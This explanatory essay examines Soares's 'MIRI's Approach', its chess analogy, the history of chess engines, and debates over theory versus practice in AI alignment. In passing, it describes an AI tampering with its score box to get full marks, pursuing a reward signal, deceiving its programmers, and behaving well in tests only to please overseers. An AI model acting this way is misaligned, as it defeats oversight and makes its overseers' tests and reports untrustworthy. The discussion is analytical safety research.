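# Nate Soares's argument for unbounded solutions in "MIRI's Approach" and its chess analogy

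## What did Soares argue in "MIRI's Approach"?

*MIRI's Approach* (2015) is an essay by Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of AI systems smarter than humans. Soares explains why MIRI studied alignment as though computing power were unlimited. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. In the essay's best-known passage, he uses the history of computer chess as an analogy. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play it perfectly, but no real computer beat the world champion until IBM's Deep Blue did in the 1990s. Soares concluded that people who cannot say how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power are probably not ready to solve it on a real computer.

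The essay appeared on MIRI's blog on 27 July 2015 and on the discussion forum LessWrong three days later. Soares had been executive director for eight weeks, having succeeded Luke Muehlhauser on 1 June (Muehlhauser 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*). MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) lists its three researchers at the time as Eliezer Yudkowsky (a co-founder), Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire. MIRI was in the middle of a six-week fundraiser, which eventually raised $631,957 from 263 donors. Soares wrote the essay as part of a series for that fundraiser, to persuade readers that MIRI's research agenda was worth funding.

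### Solving a problem in principle

An *unbounded solution* to a problem is a fully specified program that would solve it if given unlimited computing power. A *bounded solution* is a program that solves the problem well enough on a computer that someone can build. Yudkowsky uses these terms in *Unbounded analysis*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Soares mostly writes about solving a problem "in principle" or by *brute force*, which means trying every possibility. Brute force can open a combination lock with three dials in an afternoon, but with thirty dials it would take far longer than a human lifetime, even though it still works in principle.

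The brute-force method that matters most to the essay is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from 1964. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes Solomonoff's set-up as a game in which the predictor sees one bit of data per turn and has to predict the bits that follow. The method treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It rules out programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and gives more weight to the simpler programs that remain (in the usual formulation, each extra bit of program length halves the weight). AIXI also acts. Each turn it takes in one input and emits one output, which affects what the environment does next. It chooses its outputs to maximise a reward that it calculates from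 its inputs. No physical computer could run AIXI, because the calculation ranges over infinitely many programs.

### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares writes that MIRI focused on AI written as new software, not emulations of human brains. It did technical research and left policy and international coordination to others, though Soares considered them important. Its researchers looked for problems they would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". They usually simplified the challenge by assuming a very large computer and a very simple goal.

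A problem that survived this question then had to pass three filters:

- *Tractable*: researchers can do productive mathematical work on it now.
- *Uncrowded*: ordinary research on making AI more capable is unlikely to solve it.
- *Critical*: people could not safely hand it to a machine without first solving it themselves.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the revised version of the research agenda behind the essay, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give examples of what the filters exclude. They leave out program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, because an active community already works on it. They also regard computer vision as safe to delegate, since a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision were poor. Designing systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes is not safe to delegate,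 because an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers should not be trusted with that task.

Soares expected little disagreement about the filters. He said the controversial claim was that asking the selection question leads researchers to problems whose solutions will make future AI safer, whatever its architecture, and he spent the rest of the essay defending that claim.

Soares begins his defence with the danger of building powerful systems that nobody understands. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting designs used its circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, leaving the board's capacitors unused. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio reception. Soares concludes that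 testing is essential but not sufficient, and that designers of a smarter-than-human system also need to understand why its search process should produce only acceptable solutions. The example is good evidence for his claim about testing but weaker evidence for the need to understand the search process, because Bird and Layzell had overlooked a physical fact about their circuit board, and a better general theory of search might not have pointed them to it.

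### Two classes of problem and an indestructible box

The essay divides the open problems of AI into two classes, though Soares calls the division imperfect. The first class contains problems that have an unbounded solution but no practical one, and the second contains problems that nobody knows how to write even a brute-force program for. MIRI worked on the second class, while Soares thought most of the field worked on the first. He gives deep learning as an example of the field's work, describing it as a powerful tool for problems that researchers already knew how to brute-force but had found wildly intractable until a few years earlier.

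It may seem odd to say that anyone in 2015 knew how to solve computer vision, even in principle. Soares makes the case with a thought experiment. Imagine an indestructible box that produces a picture and some questions about it, waits for answers, scores them for accuracy and then starts again. A bounded version of AIXI would get very good at answering:

1. List every program up to some maximum complexity, and treat each one as a guess about how the box works.
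2. Discard the programs that conflict with what the box has done so far.
3. Weight the remaining programs by simplicity.
4. For each possible course of action, run the remaining programs to see what score they predict.
5. Take the course of action with the best weighted prediction.

The same procedure works for language if the box produces conversations instead of pictures. It requires only the score and never has to represent what a cat or a verb is.

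The box has to be indestructible because the procedure looks for whatever action leads to the highest score. If the box can break, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to be prising it open and altering it so that it always gives full marks. Soares therefore claims to have, in principle, a way of maximising a score that arrives through a protected channel. That covers vision and language tests and, roughly speaking, all of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but not goals that concern the world outside the channel.

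### The diamond example

To show what such a goal involves, Soares asks how one would program a Jupiter-sized computer to maximise the amount of diamond in existence. This machine can go online and use robotic laboratories and factories, and a carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four others. Soares sets aside any concern about how the computer gets the carbon.

In outline, the program uses its observations to refine an internal model of its surroundings and predicts the outcome of each available plan. It then ranks the predicted futures and carries out a plan that leads to a good one. Soares notes that a real system would mix these steps together, since predicting a future in detail would be wasteful if it were obviously going to rank badly.

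Brute force can find programs that reproduce the computer's observations, just as it did with the box, but those programs are opaque. The procedure can run one and read off the sensory data it predicts, but it has no way to identify which part of the program, if any, represents a carbon atom. This did not matter when the goal was a score, because the score was part of the output. The output doesn't include the amount of diamond in the universe, so the ranking step lacks the quantity it needs.

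One could try to get round this by having a person press a reward button whenever the machine does something useful for making diamond. The programmers can identify the reward signal in the model by hand, which turns the problem into one that AIXI can handle. Soares objects that the machine then pursues the signal, and that a button pressed by a less intelligent supervisor will not always be enough to define correct behaviour for a highly intelligent system.

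Labelling the carbon atoms by hand would not last either, because the model changes as the machine learns. The month before, while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares had given the example of a machine that starts with a model made of atoms and later develops one made of nuclei. Its designers want it to work out that the old carbon atoms are the new six-proton atoms, rather than decide that none of these things is "true carbon" and search the universe for some. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of basic things that a model contains.

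The essay adds, without elaborating, that nobody could brute-force the prediction and ranking steps either. The agenda gives part of the explanation. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it did something it is not going to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program playing against an exact copy of itself can be sure that the copy will make the same choice. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed while varying the program's own, and so recommends betrayal. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general rule for such cases, and more computing power does not supply one.

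Kaj Sotala, commenting under the LessWrong copy of the essay, suspected that the assumption of unlimited computing power had created the puzzle about carbon. AIXI can look for a single true model of everything, so it can fail when that model turns out to contain no atoms. A machine with limited resources would have to keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them. Its designers would need to keep "carbon atom" in one model linked to the right arrangement of particles in another. Sotala thought any general AI would need this ability, and expected researchers to develop it through experiment whether or not they cared about safety. If that is right, the problem is real but does not meet Soares's own criterion that a problem be "uncrowded".

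### The chess passage

The chess story comes in the third part of the essay, under the claim that working out how to solve a problem in principle "yields many benefits". Two technical ideas matter here. A game tree is the branching structure of all the positions that legal moves can reach from a given position. Backtracking means following one line of the tree to its end, then returning to the last branch to try the next. Set out in steps, and joined to the diamond example, the reasoning runs as follows:

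1. Poe held that a calculating machine could not play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does.
2. Shannon showed how to program a computer to play perfect chess, though a practical program that could beat the world champion took another forty-six years.
3. Someone with Poe's knowledge, who did not yet understand game trees and backtracking, "would probably not be ready to start writing practical chess programs".
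4. In general, if you cannot say how you would write a program given an arbitrarily large computer, you "probably aren't yet ready to design a practical approximation", and "it's likely that you're missing some important conceptual tools".
5. Nobody can yet say how to write a program that reliably pursues even a simple goal in the real world, given an arbitrarily large computer.
6. So the would-be designers of aligned AI are probably missing conceptual tools, and looking for unbounded solutions is a way to find them.

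The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which generalizes from one episode to a rule. Soares hedges this step with "probably" and "likely", so a single practical invention that preceded its theory would not refute him. He gives a possible example earlier in the essay, where he grants that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far with no formal understanding of probability theory, and says only that they would have found it harder to design *highly reliable* algorithms.

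The practical solution takes concepts from the unbounded one, such as the game tree. Soares writes that the point of a formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms". Deep Blue did not compute the full game tree, and the AI company DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI. Soares did hope for a closer connection for world models, where he suspected that a brute-force method for building models with many levels would be easier to scale down than Solomonoff induction.

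Some readers still thought Soares was asking for perfection. Jacob Cannell, another commenter on LessWrong, thought the essay showed an old-fashioned computer scientist's obsession with exact solutions, whereas modern machine learning relied on approximations tested by experiment. Soares replied that exact solutions were "clearly off the table" for a machine modelling a world that contains it, and that he would readily accept an answer that relied heavily on statistical modelling. He wanted to know how to set up a system so that it would knowably and reliably build such models. Cannell thought this knowledge would have to come largely from experiments.

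### Where the analogy came from

Soares had already compared Poe and Shannon in the research agenda he wrote with Fallenstein, which MIRI released on 23 December 2014. There, he and Fallenstein use the comparison to argue that a designer who does not yet have the ideas of trees and backtracking would struggle to give good reasons for trusting a chess program's rules of thumb. They acknowledge that application has come before theory in many fields, but say that for safety-critical systems it is "crucial that the theory come first". In the revised agenda, they keep the chess passage but say only that "certain theoretical insights" have to come first. The revision also has four filters, one more than the essay. The additional filter, "focused", restricts the work to tools that help with aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general.

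"MIRI's Approach" (July 2015) uses the chess analogy to discuss when a designer is ready to *write* a chess program, rather than when a designer could *trust* one, as in the agenda. The test of readiness is whether the designer could write the program given an arbitrarily large computer. The other main addition is a division of AI problems into two classes.

The diamond example has a similar history. A short version appears in the agenda, and Yudkowsky (2015) had posed it as an open problem on Arbital in April, in *Diamond maximizer*. He explained that he chose diamond because physics makes it clear what counts as diamond.

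Yudkowsky tells the chess story in much less guarded terms in *Unbounded analysis* and in a separate Arbital entry on the Mechanical Turk, the supposed chess automaton that Poe was writing about. Soares writes "probably", but Yudkowsky writes that if you cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power, "you definitely can't solve it using bounded computing power". He says a person in Poe's position is "confused about the nature of the cognitive work", and that writing out an unbounded program exposes the confusion. He imagines a programmer who has a philosophical theory of the "ideal goodness" of chess moves and tries to code it. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, puts in random numbers for the goodness of each move, and then can't replace them because the theory doesn't include a way to compute goodness.

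*Unbounded analysis* also lists dangers, which the essay does not. Nobody can run the programs, so researchers miss some mistakes that running them would reveal. A researcher may also simplify away the confusing part of the problem, or hide it in a term of an equation that no one knows how to calculate. Yudkowsky says that a paper being too easy to write is a warning sign of either error.

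## Does the history of chess machines support the analogy?

Soares's chess history is accurate in outline, but it leaves out the people who worked on the problem between Poe and Shannon and describes only a small part of Shannon's paper.

### Poe and the Mechanical Turk

In 1769 Baron Wolfgang von Kempelen built a figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet full of machinery and appeared to play chess by itself. Johann Maelzel later bought it and toured the United States with it, where Edgar Allan Poe watched it play in Richmond, Virginia. In his April 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Poe argued that somebody was hiding inside the cabinet, and he was right.

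Poe compares the Turk with the calculating machine of Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers. He argues that gears can carry out a calculation because the data fix every step, but in chess "no especial second move follows of necessity" from the first, and spectators disagree about what to play. He adds that even if the machine's own movements were determinate, its opponent's "indeterminate will" would disrupt them. He concludes that a mind must be directing the Turk.

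A chess machine doesn't have to deduce the opponent's next move from the position, which Poe is right to say nobody can do. It needs a rule that gives a reply to every position it might face, and it can apply that rule after the opponent moves. The opponent's move is new data, like a second sum typed into a calculator. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gives about the simplest such rule, which is to number the legal moves in some standard order and always play the first. A machine that followed this rule would play terrible chess, but each of its steps would be as determinate as those of Babbage's machine.

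A forum comment, *What credit is Poe due?*, partly defends Poe on the grounds that the computer needed for chess would have been too big to be an automaton. That supports Poe's conclusion about the Turk but not his reasoning, which had nothing to do with size.

Later in the Southern Literary Messenger article, Poe adds that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a true machine "would always win". He reasons that an inventor who had found the principle for playing chess could extend it to win one game, and extend it further to win them all. Poe was partly right, because with unlimited computing power a single method does extend from weak play to perfect play, though perfect play guarantees only a draw if the starting position is a draw, as Shannon thought the records of master games suggested. But Poe overlooked how much computing power this takes. A machine that has only enough to run a rough approximation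 of the method will win some games and lose others, as the Turk did. Shannon mentions Poe's essay once, to call this argument "a clear 'non sequitur'".

### Shannon's perfect player

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explains perfect play in one paragraph. The machine considers every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line does end, because the rules provide for a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from the endings. The rule for doing so is called minimax. If V(P) is the value of a position P to White, then:

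- If the game is over in P, V(P) is +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win.
- If it is White's turn in P, V(P) is the highest value among the positions White can move to.
- If it is Black's turn in P, V(P) is the lowest value among the positions Black can move to.

Suppose White can play move A or move B, Black has two replies to each, and the game then ends:

| White's move | Value after Black's first reply | Value after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
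|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Black will answer A with a winning reply, so A is worth −1. B leads to a draw at worst, so it is worth 0 and White plays it. Either move could lead to a White win, but only if Black makes a mistake.

No one can run this calculation for a whole game. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 10³ possibilities for each pair of moves by White and Black. A game of 40 such pairs has about 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, a machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years, well above this minimum.) He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, which would need around 10⁴³ entries.

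### The rest of Shannon's paper

Soares describes Shannon's paper as an explanation of how to program a computer to play perfect chess. The paper does include such an explanation, but Shannon calls perfect play "quite impractical" and says it is not the problem he is trying to solve. He wants a machine that plays "a tolerably good game" and spends most of the paper on how to program one.

Shannon's main tool is an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without playing the game out. His example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. He offers these numbers as rough estimates.

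Shannon's type A program looks ahead a fixed number of moves, applies the formula to every position it reaches, and then uses minimax as though the estimates were final results. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean about 10⁹ evaluations. Even at a microsecond each, which Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would take over 16 minutes per move. It would also play badly, because its search might stop in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead.

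A type B program follows each line until the position is quiet, up to perhaps ten moves, and ignores moves that look pointless. Shannon had evidence that strong players are selective in this way. In one of Adriaan de Groot's experiments, a chess master thinking aloud considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

Both types of program keep the perfect player's tree and minimax rule, and replace only the final outcomes with estimates. This is good evidence for Soares's claim that an unbounded solution supplies concepts for a bounded one. The paper is less helpful for judging how long the unbounded solution should come before the bounded one, since Shannon published them together.

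### What the story leaves out

Babbage disagreed with Poe and argued in his 1864 memoirs that an automaton could play any game of skill. He outlined a procedure in which the machine checks whether it can win on its next move, then whether its opponent threatens to win, and then looks further ahead. He hoped to raise money by exhibiting a machine that played noughts and crosses, but never built it.

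The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a chess machine, which Shannon dates to 1914. It played the endgame of king and rook against king and forced checkmate whatever its human opponent did. It needed no tree search, because a short list of explicit rules covers that endgame. The American company Westinghouse later built a machine that played the matchstick game Nim perfectly, using a simple formula that shows whether a position is won or lost.

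Torres y Quevedo's machine worked decades before Shannon described a general method for chess. It isn't a counterexample to Soares's argument, because its designer had a complete solution to the small problem he chose. It does show that someone can make progress on part of a problem without knowing how to solve the whole, and that a complete solution doesn't have to involve a game tree.

Mathematicians had also worked out much of the theory before Shannon. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo used set theory to analyse when a chess player can force a win. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither was trying to build a chess machine. Shannon drew on von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book for the result that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw.

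Alan Turing and David Champernowne devised a program for the full game in 1948, before Shannon's paper appeared. The program looked a short way ahead and scored the resulting positions. No computer at the time could run it, so Turing carried out its instructions by hand in a 1952 game against a colleague, and lost. The program was bounded from the start, but it came after Zermelo's and von Neumann's work. None of these people produced a program for the full game before mathematicians understood forced wins, so the history is consistent with the order of events that Soares relies on.

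### Deep Blue

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built at IBM. The 1997 version had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. During that year's match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, it averaged 126 million positions per second on searches longer than a minute. Three minutes at that rate comes to about 23 billion positions, a tiny fraction of Shannon's 10¹²⁰.

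Deep Blue combined Shannon's two types of program. It searched every line to a minimum depth as "insurance" against simple errors, and followed forcing lines much further. In three minutes it typically searched all lines about twelve moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. Its evaluation function had over 8,000 features. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, Campbell and colleagues decided the search was good enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on evaluation.

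The chips also used alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that programmers developed in the 1950s and that is not in Shannon's paper. In the small tree above, suppose the program examines B first and finds that it is worth 0, then looks at A's reply worth −1. A cannot be worth more than −1, whatever its other reply is worth, so the program can skip that reply and play B. If it had examined A first, it would have needed to examine all four endings.

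Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the program tries the best moves first. With 30 legal moves per position and three moves for each side, plain minimax evaluates 729 million final positions, while alpha-beta with ideal ordering needs about 54,000. Pruning gives the same answer as plain minimax, but nobody could have invented it without first having the idea of a tree and a rule for working back up from the final positions. Pruning is probably the clearest case in chess of an unbounded solution making a practical improvement possible.

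Soares writes that Deep Blue came forty-six years after Shannon's paper, while Yudkowsky says forty-seven. Soares doesn't explain his count, but Deep Blue played Kasparov in two matches. On 10 February 1996 it became the first machine to win a game against a reigning world champion at normal time limits, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, an archived Wikipedia article. Kasparov won that match 4–2, and Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Forty-six years fits the 1996 game, but Yudkowsky's figure better fits the match victory.

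### Game trees in newer engines

If Soares is right that the lasting product of an unbounded solution is its concepts, those concepts should still be useful in engines that work very differently from Deep Blue. Stockfish, for years the strongest engine, is an easy case because it still uses alpha-beta search, though a neural network now helps to evaluate positions, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains.

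AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, departs further from Shannon's design. It learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its own evaluation function according to its results, but thought the available methods impractical. AlphaZero also replaced alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree selectively, mostly exploring moves that its neural network rates highly. It averages the estimates below each move instead of taking the worst one. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case in calling the search algorithms of modern engines "largely unchanged" since von Neumann and Shannon, although AlphaZero does still search a tree of moves.

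A harder case is a network that plays without searching at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to estimate the value of each legal move directly from the position. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site it managed only 2299. (Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.)

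Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows the same design. They tested each engine with a small search and with its networks alone. One network suggests moves and the other estimates the result:

| Engine | Move network alone | Value network alone | Networks with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
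| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Their own transformer scored 2299 in this tournament. The engines had different training and inputs, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but search raised each engine's score by more than 400 points.

Search also played a part in training the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish, which uses tree search, evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one processor about 8,864 days, and the network learned to imitate them. Leela's move network learns similarly, from the moves Leela's own search selects. So far, networks that play at this level without search have depended on training data produced by search.

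Results from 2026 show that search during play still matters too. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1,658 by itself and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less on a single graphics card. Gains shrank as searches increased, and the last tenfold increase added 137 points. On one leading rating list in April, Stockfish stood at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). But Leela, using search with the network from *Chessformer* (2026), outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several elite tournaments.

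### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that does no explicit search might still have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on Leela's move network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one winning line, which starts with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

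The network keeps separate internal data for each square of the board. To see which squares mattered, Jenner and colleagues replaced the data for one square at a time with data from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its data in one of the later layers had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal data also identified the second move with 92% accuracy. The network had apparently computed a future move and used it to choose the present one.

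Following one line is much less than searching a tree, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found something more like branching. In positions with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both sides, though the classifier's accuracy at that distance was low.

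The network sometimes finds the correct move but plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified 8,648 puzzles where the correct move appeared in the network's middle layers but was not its final choice. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers shifted the output toward safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers counteracted that shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position where White can give checkmate at once. A newer Leela network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8%, below another move at 35.8%. Minimax would find that checkmate by searching one move ahead, so whatever these networks have learned lacks the guarantee that comes with Shannon's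 method.

Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to design a chess engine by hand, so they know what kind of reasoning to look for. Soares hoped that theory would give researchers tools for inspecting search processes they had not written. Theory has given them such tools in chess, even for networks that nobody programmed to search.

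## Must understanding in principle come before a practical algorithm?

The general rule that Soares draws from chess combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- *The existence claim*: if no program could solve a problem with unlimited computing power, no program can solve it with less.
- *The readiness claim*: someone who cannot state an unbounded solution is probably not ready to design a practical one.
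- *The safety claim*: where mistakes could be catastrophic, theory ought to come first.

### What unlimited computing power guarantees

The existence claim is true because a bigger computer can run any program that a smaller one can. Soares wrote in reply to a comment under MIRI's essay that if you have a lot of computing power, "you can always just... not use it". Every bounded solution is therefore also an unbounded solution, so a problem with no unbounded solutions has no bounded ones.

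This is a fact about which programs exist, and it holds regardless of what anyone understands. A program for perfect chess was mathematically possible in 1836, when Poe argued that no machine could play. Yudkowsky writes that people who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power "definitely" can't solve it with less. If he means that they don't know a solution, he is still right, but only because anyone who has a working practical program can use the same program as an unbounded solution. They don't need to have found an unbounded solution first or to know why their program works.

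In a December 2014 LessWrong discussion of the research agenda, Soares acknowledged that a genetic algorithm could surely produce a very strong chess program, though he didn't expect this to be the shortest or safest route. It therefore doesn't follow from the existence claim that theorists have to go first.

### Did theory come first in other fields?

The readiness claim is about people, so history is relevant to it. Besides chess, Soares cites the theory of computation, probability theory and the founding of DeepMind.

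In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what a mechanical procedure can and cannot compute, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. According to *Unbounded analysis*, their work is the most obvious reason Shannon had an easier time than Poe. But Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s and outlined a look-ahead procedure for games by 1864, without this theory. Konrad Zuse built a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing of Turing's paper.

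Soares considers probability theory a particularly good analogy. For centuries, attempts to formalise ideas about uncertainty led to paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm axioms in 1933. AI researchers now use the theory to analyse many kinds of systems, although nobody tries to build a perfect probabilistic reasoner. This is good evidence that foundations are useful but weaker evidence that they have to come first, because mathematicians were calculating gambling odds in the seventeenth century and insurers were pricing annuities from mortality tables long before Kolmogorov was born.

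DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four signs that it was the right time to start work on general AI. But Legg was one of the founders, and the company's early success with Atari games came from combining neural networks with Q-learning, a 1989 method not derived from AIXI. Jacob Cannell, the LessWrong commenter who had accused Soares of wanting exact solutions, pointed out that machine learning researchers paid AIXI little attention. He estimated that AIXI papers had about 100 references and found one mention of AIXI on Reddit's machine learning forum.

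Steam engines are the standard example of practice coming first. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of what such engines could achieve until 1824. Carnot's ideal engine resembles an unbounded solution because it sets a limit for real engines, though nobody could use it, since it has to run infinitely slowly. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it takes in into work. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and surroundings at 20 °C (293 K), that is about 21%. Later engineers, including Rudolf Diesel, used Carnot's ideas to design better engines, as Soares would predict. But Carnot reached those ideas by thinking about engines that people were already running.

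Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory, and that people might build a superintelligent system out of heuristics they understand poorly. They doubt that anyone could then align it. Their agenda therefore rests on the claim that safety requires understanding in principle, and they do not insist that such understanding must come before capable AI.

### Bridges, aircraft and brains

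In comments on the agenda's 2014 announcement, LessWrong readers objected that engineers could not build long bridges or aircraft from the basic laws of physics alone. Engineers also needed experiments, because they could not predict from those laws how materials and airflow would behave. Soares agreed that experiments are necessary both before the theory, to find out which questions to ask, and after it, to deal with the complications. He claimed only that designers need the relevant physics before they attempt something like a Boeing 747.

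That is a more modest position than "theory first", and it fits the history of flight quite well. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with the help of measurements from their own wind tunnel, before anyone had a satisfactory theory of lift, but the engineers who later designed jet airliners relied on such a theory.

The commenter Mark Friedenbach objected to a more basic assumption, that practical heuristics approximate some ideal solution. He saw no evidence that general intelligence has one. The only known example of general intelligence is the human brain, which he described as a network of learned heuristics that keeps changing. People manage without a rigorous theory of counterfactuals or an explicit set of logical assumptions. He preferred designs such as CogPrime, which links many specialised pattern recognisers and learned procedures.

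Soares answered such proposals by imagining two people who try to convince Poe that a machine could play chess. Person 1 says that humans are machines too, so a machine with enough gears will eventually become conscious and then play chess. Person 2 explains how to work through the possible future games from a position and choose moves that tend to lead to victory. Soares would trust Person 2 to write a chess program, and CogPrime sounded to him like Person 1's answer. He conceded that adding gears could probably produce general intelligence, as evolution had. But he thought it would be hard to put the right gears in the right places on purpose, and that this approach was more likely to produce an AI with the wrong goals.

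The readiness claim is about designers, and evolution is not a designer, so the brain is not a decisive counterexample. A better counterexample would be engineers who produce general abilities through a training process without being able to give Person 2's kind of explanation. Companies have since built large language models in roughly this way.

### Approximations found by experiment

Cannell took computer graphics as his model for AI research. A graphics engine relies on a few simple principles and a huge number of special-case shortcuts. Its designers judge a new technique by trying it, because the trade-offs between accuracy and computation are too complicated to analyse formally.

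Soares replied that people could have said the same about the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of logical statements using many improvised rules. Their builders might have concluded that there was nothing better to find. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent a problem as a network showing which variables depend directly on which others. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, a graphical model needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers. Soares expected that AI still lacked several tools as important as this one.

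Cannell agreed that graphical models were a key development, but said they had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, computer vision and speech recognition, hand-built systems stayed dominant for decades until neural networks began to displace them. If he is right, Pearl's work shows that theory can replace improvised methods, but not that it usually does.

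Another commenter, Squark, thought Cannell had confused two distinctions, one between exact and approximate solutions and the other between finding solutions by theory and by experiment. Computer scientists have plenty of theory about approximate algorithms. This is a good answer to the charge that theorists want perfection, but it doesn't show that they should begin by assuming unlimited computing power.

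Kaj Sotala questioned that assumption. He accepted that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, but thought that assuming it could misdirect researchers' attention. His example was the puzzle about finding carbon atoms in a changing world model. Cannell's example was simulating an infinite universe. Someone with unlimited computing power might try to calculate all of it. A good practical program would calculate only what an observer can see, as some video games do, so the amount of computation wouldn't depend on the size of the universe.

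Sotala's objection is compatible with the existence claim, since the practical program would also run on the unlimited computer. But a researcher who assumes such a computer has less reason to think of that program.

### When mistakes are catastrophic

The safety claim is about what people ought to do, so examples of practice coming first don't refute it. Steam boilers exploded and killed people throughout the nineteenth century, and engineers learned from the explosions. Soares worries that people may not get to learn from the failure of a smarter-than-human AI.

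Soares and Fallenstein want designers to know exactly what problem a system should solve and why that particular system will solve it, though they do not ask for a complete theory in advance. They accept that explaining why a particular system works has to wait until practical systems exist, but think researchers can already study the problem.

Cannell proposed testing instead. Developers could start with perhaps a hundred childlike AIs in a simulated world, observe which designs behaved altruistically, and develop those further as the systems became more capable. A commenter called Manfred gave two reasons why good behaviour in such tests might not last:

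- An AI that depends on people has a reason to please them whatever its goals are. If well-meaning and ill-meaning systems are equally likely to pass a test, then passing it a hundred times is no evidence of good intentions.
- A more capable AI has more options. A weak machine that wants stamps can only buy them. A cleverer one could also steal money or buy a printing press, and its behaviour as a weak machine would not reveal whether it was willing to.

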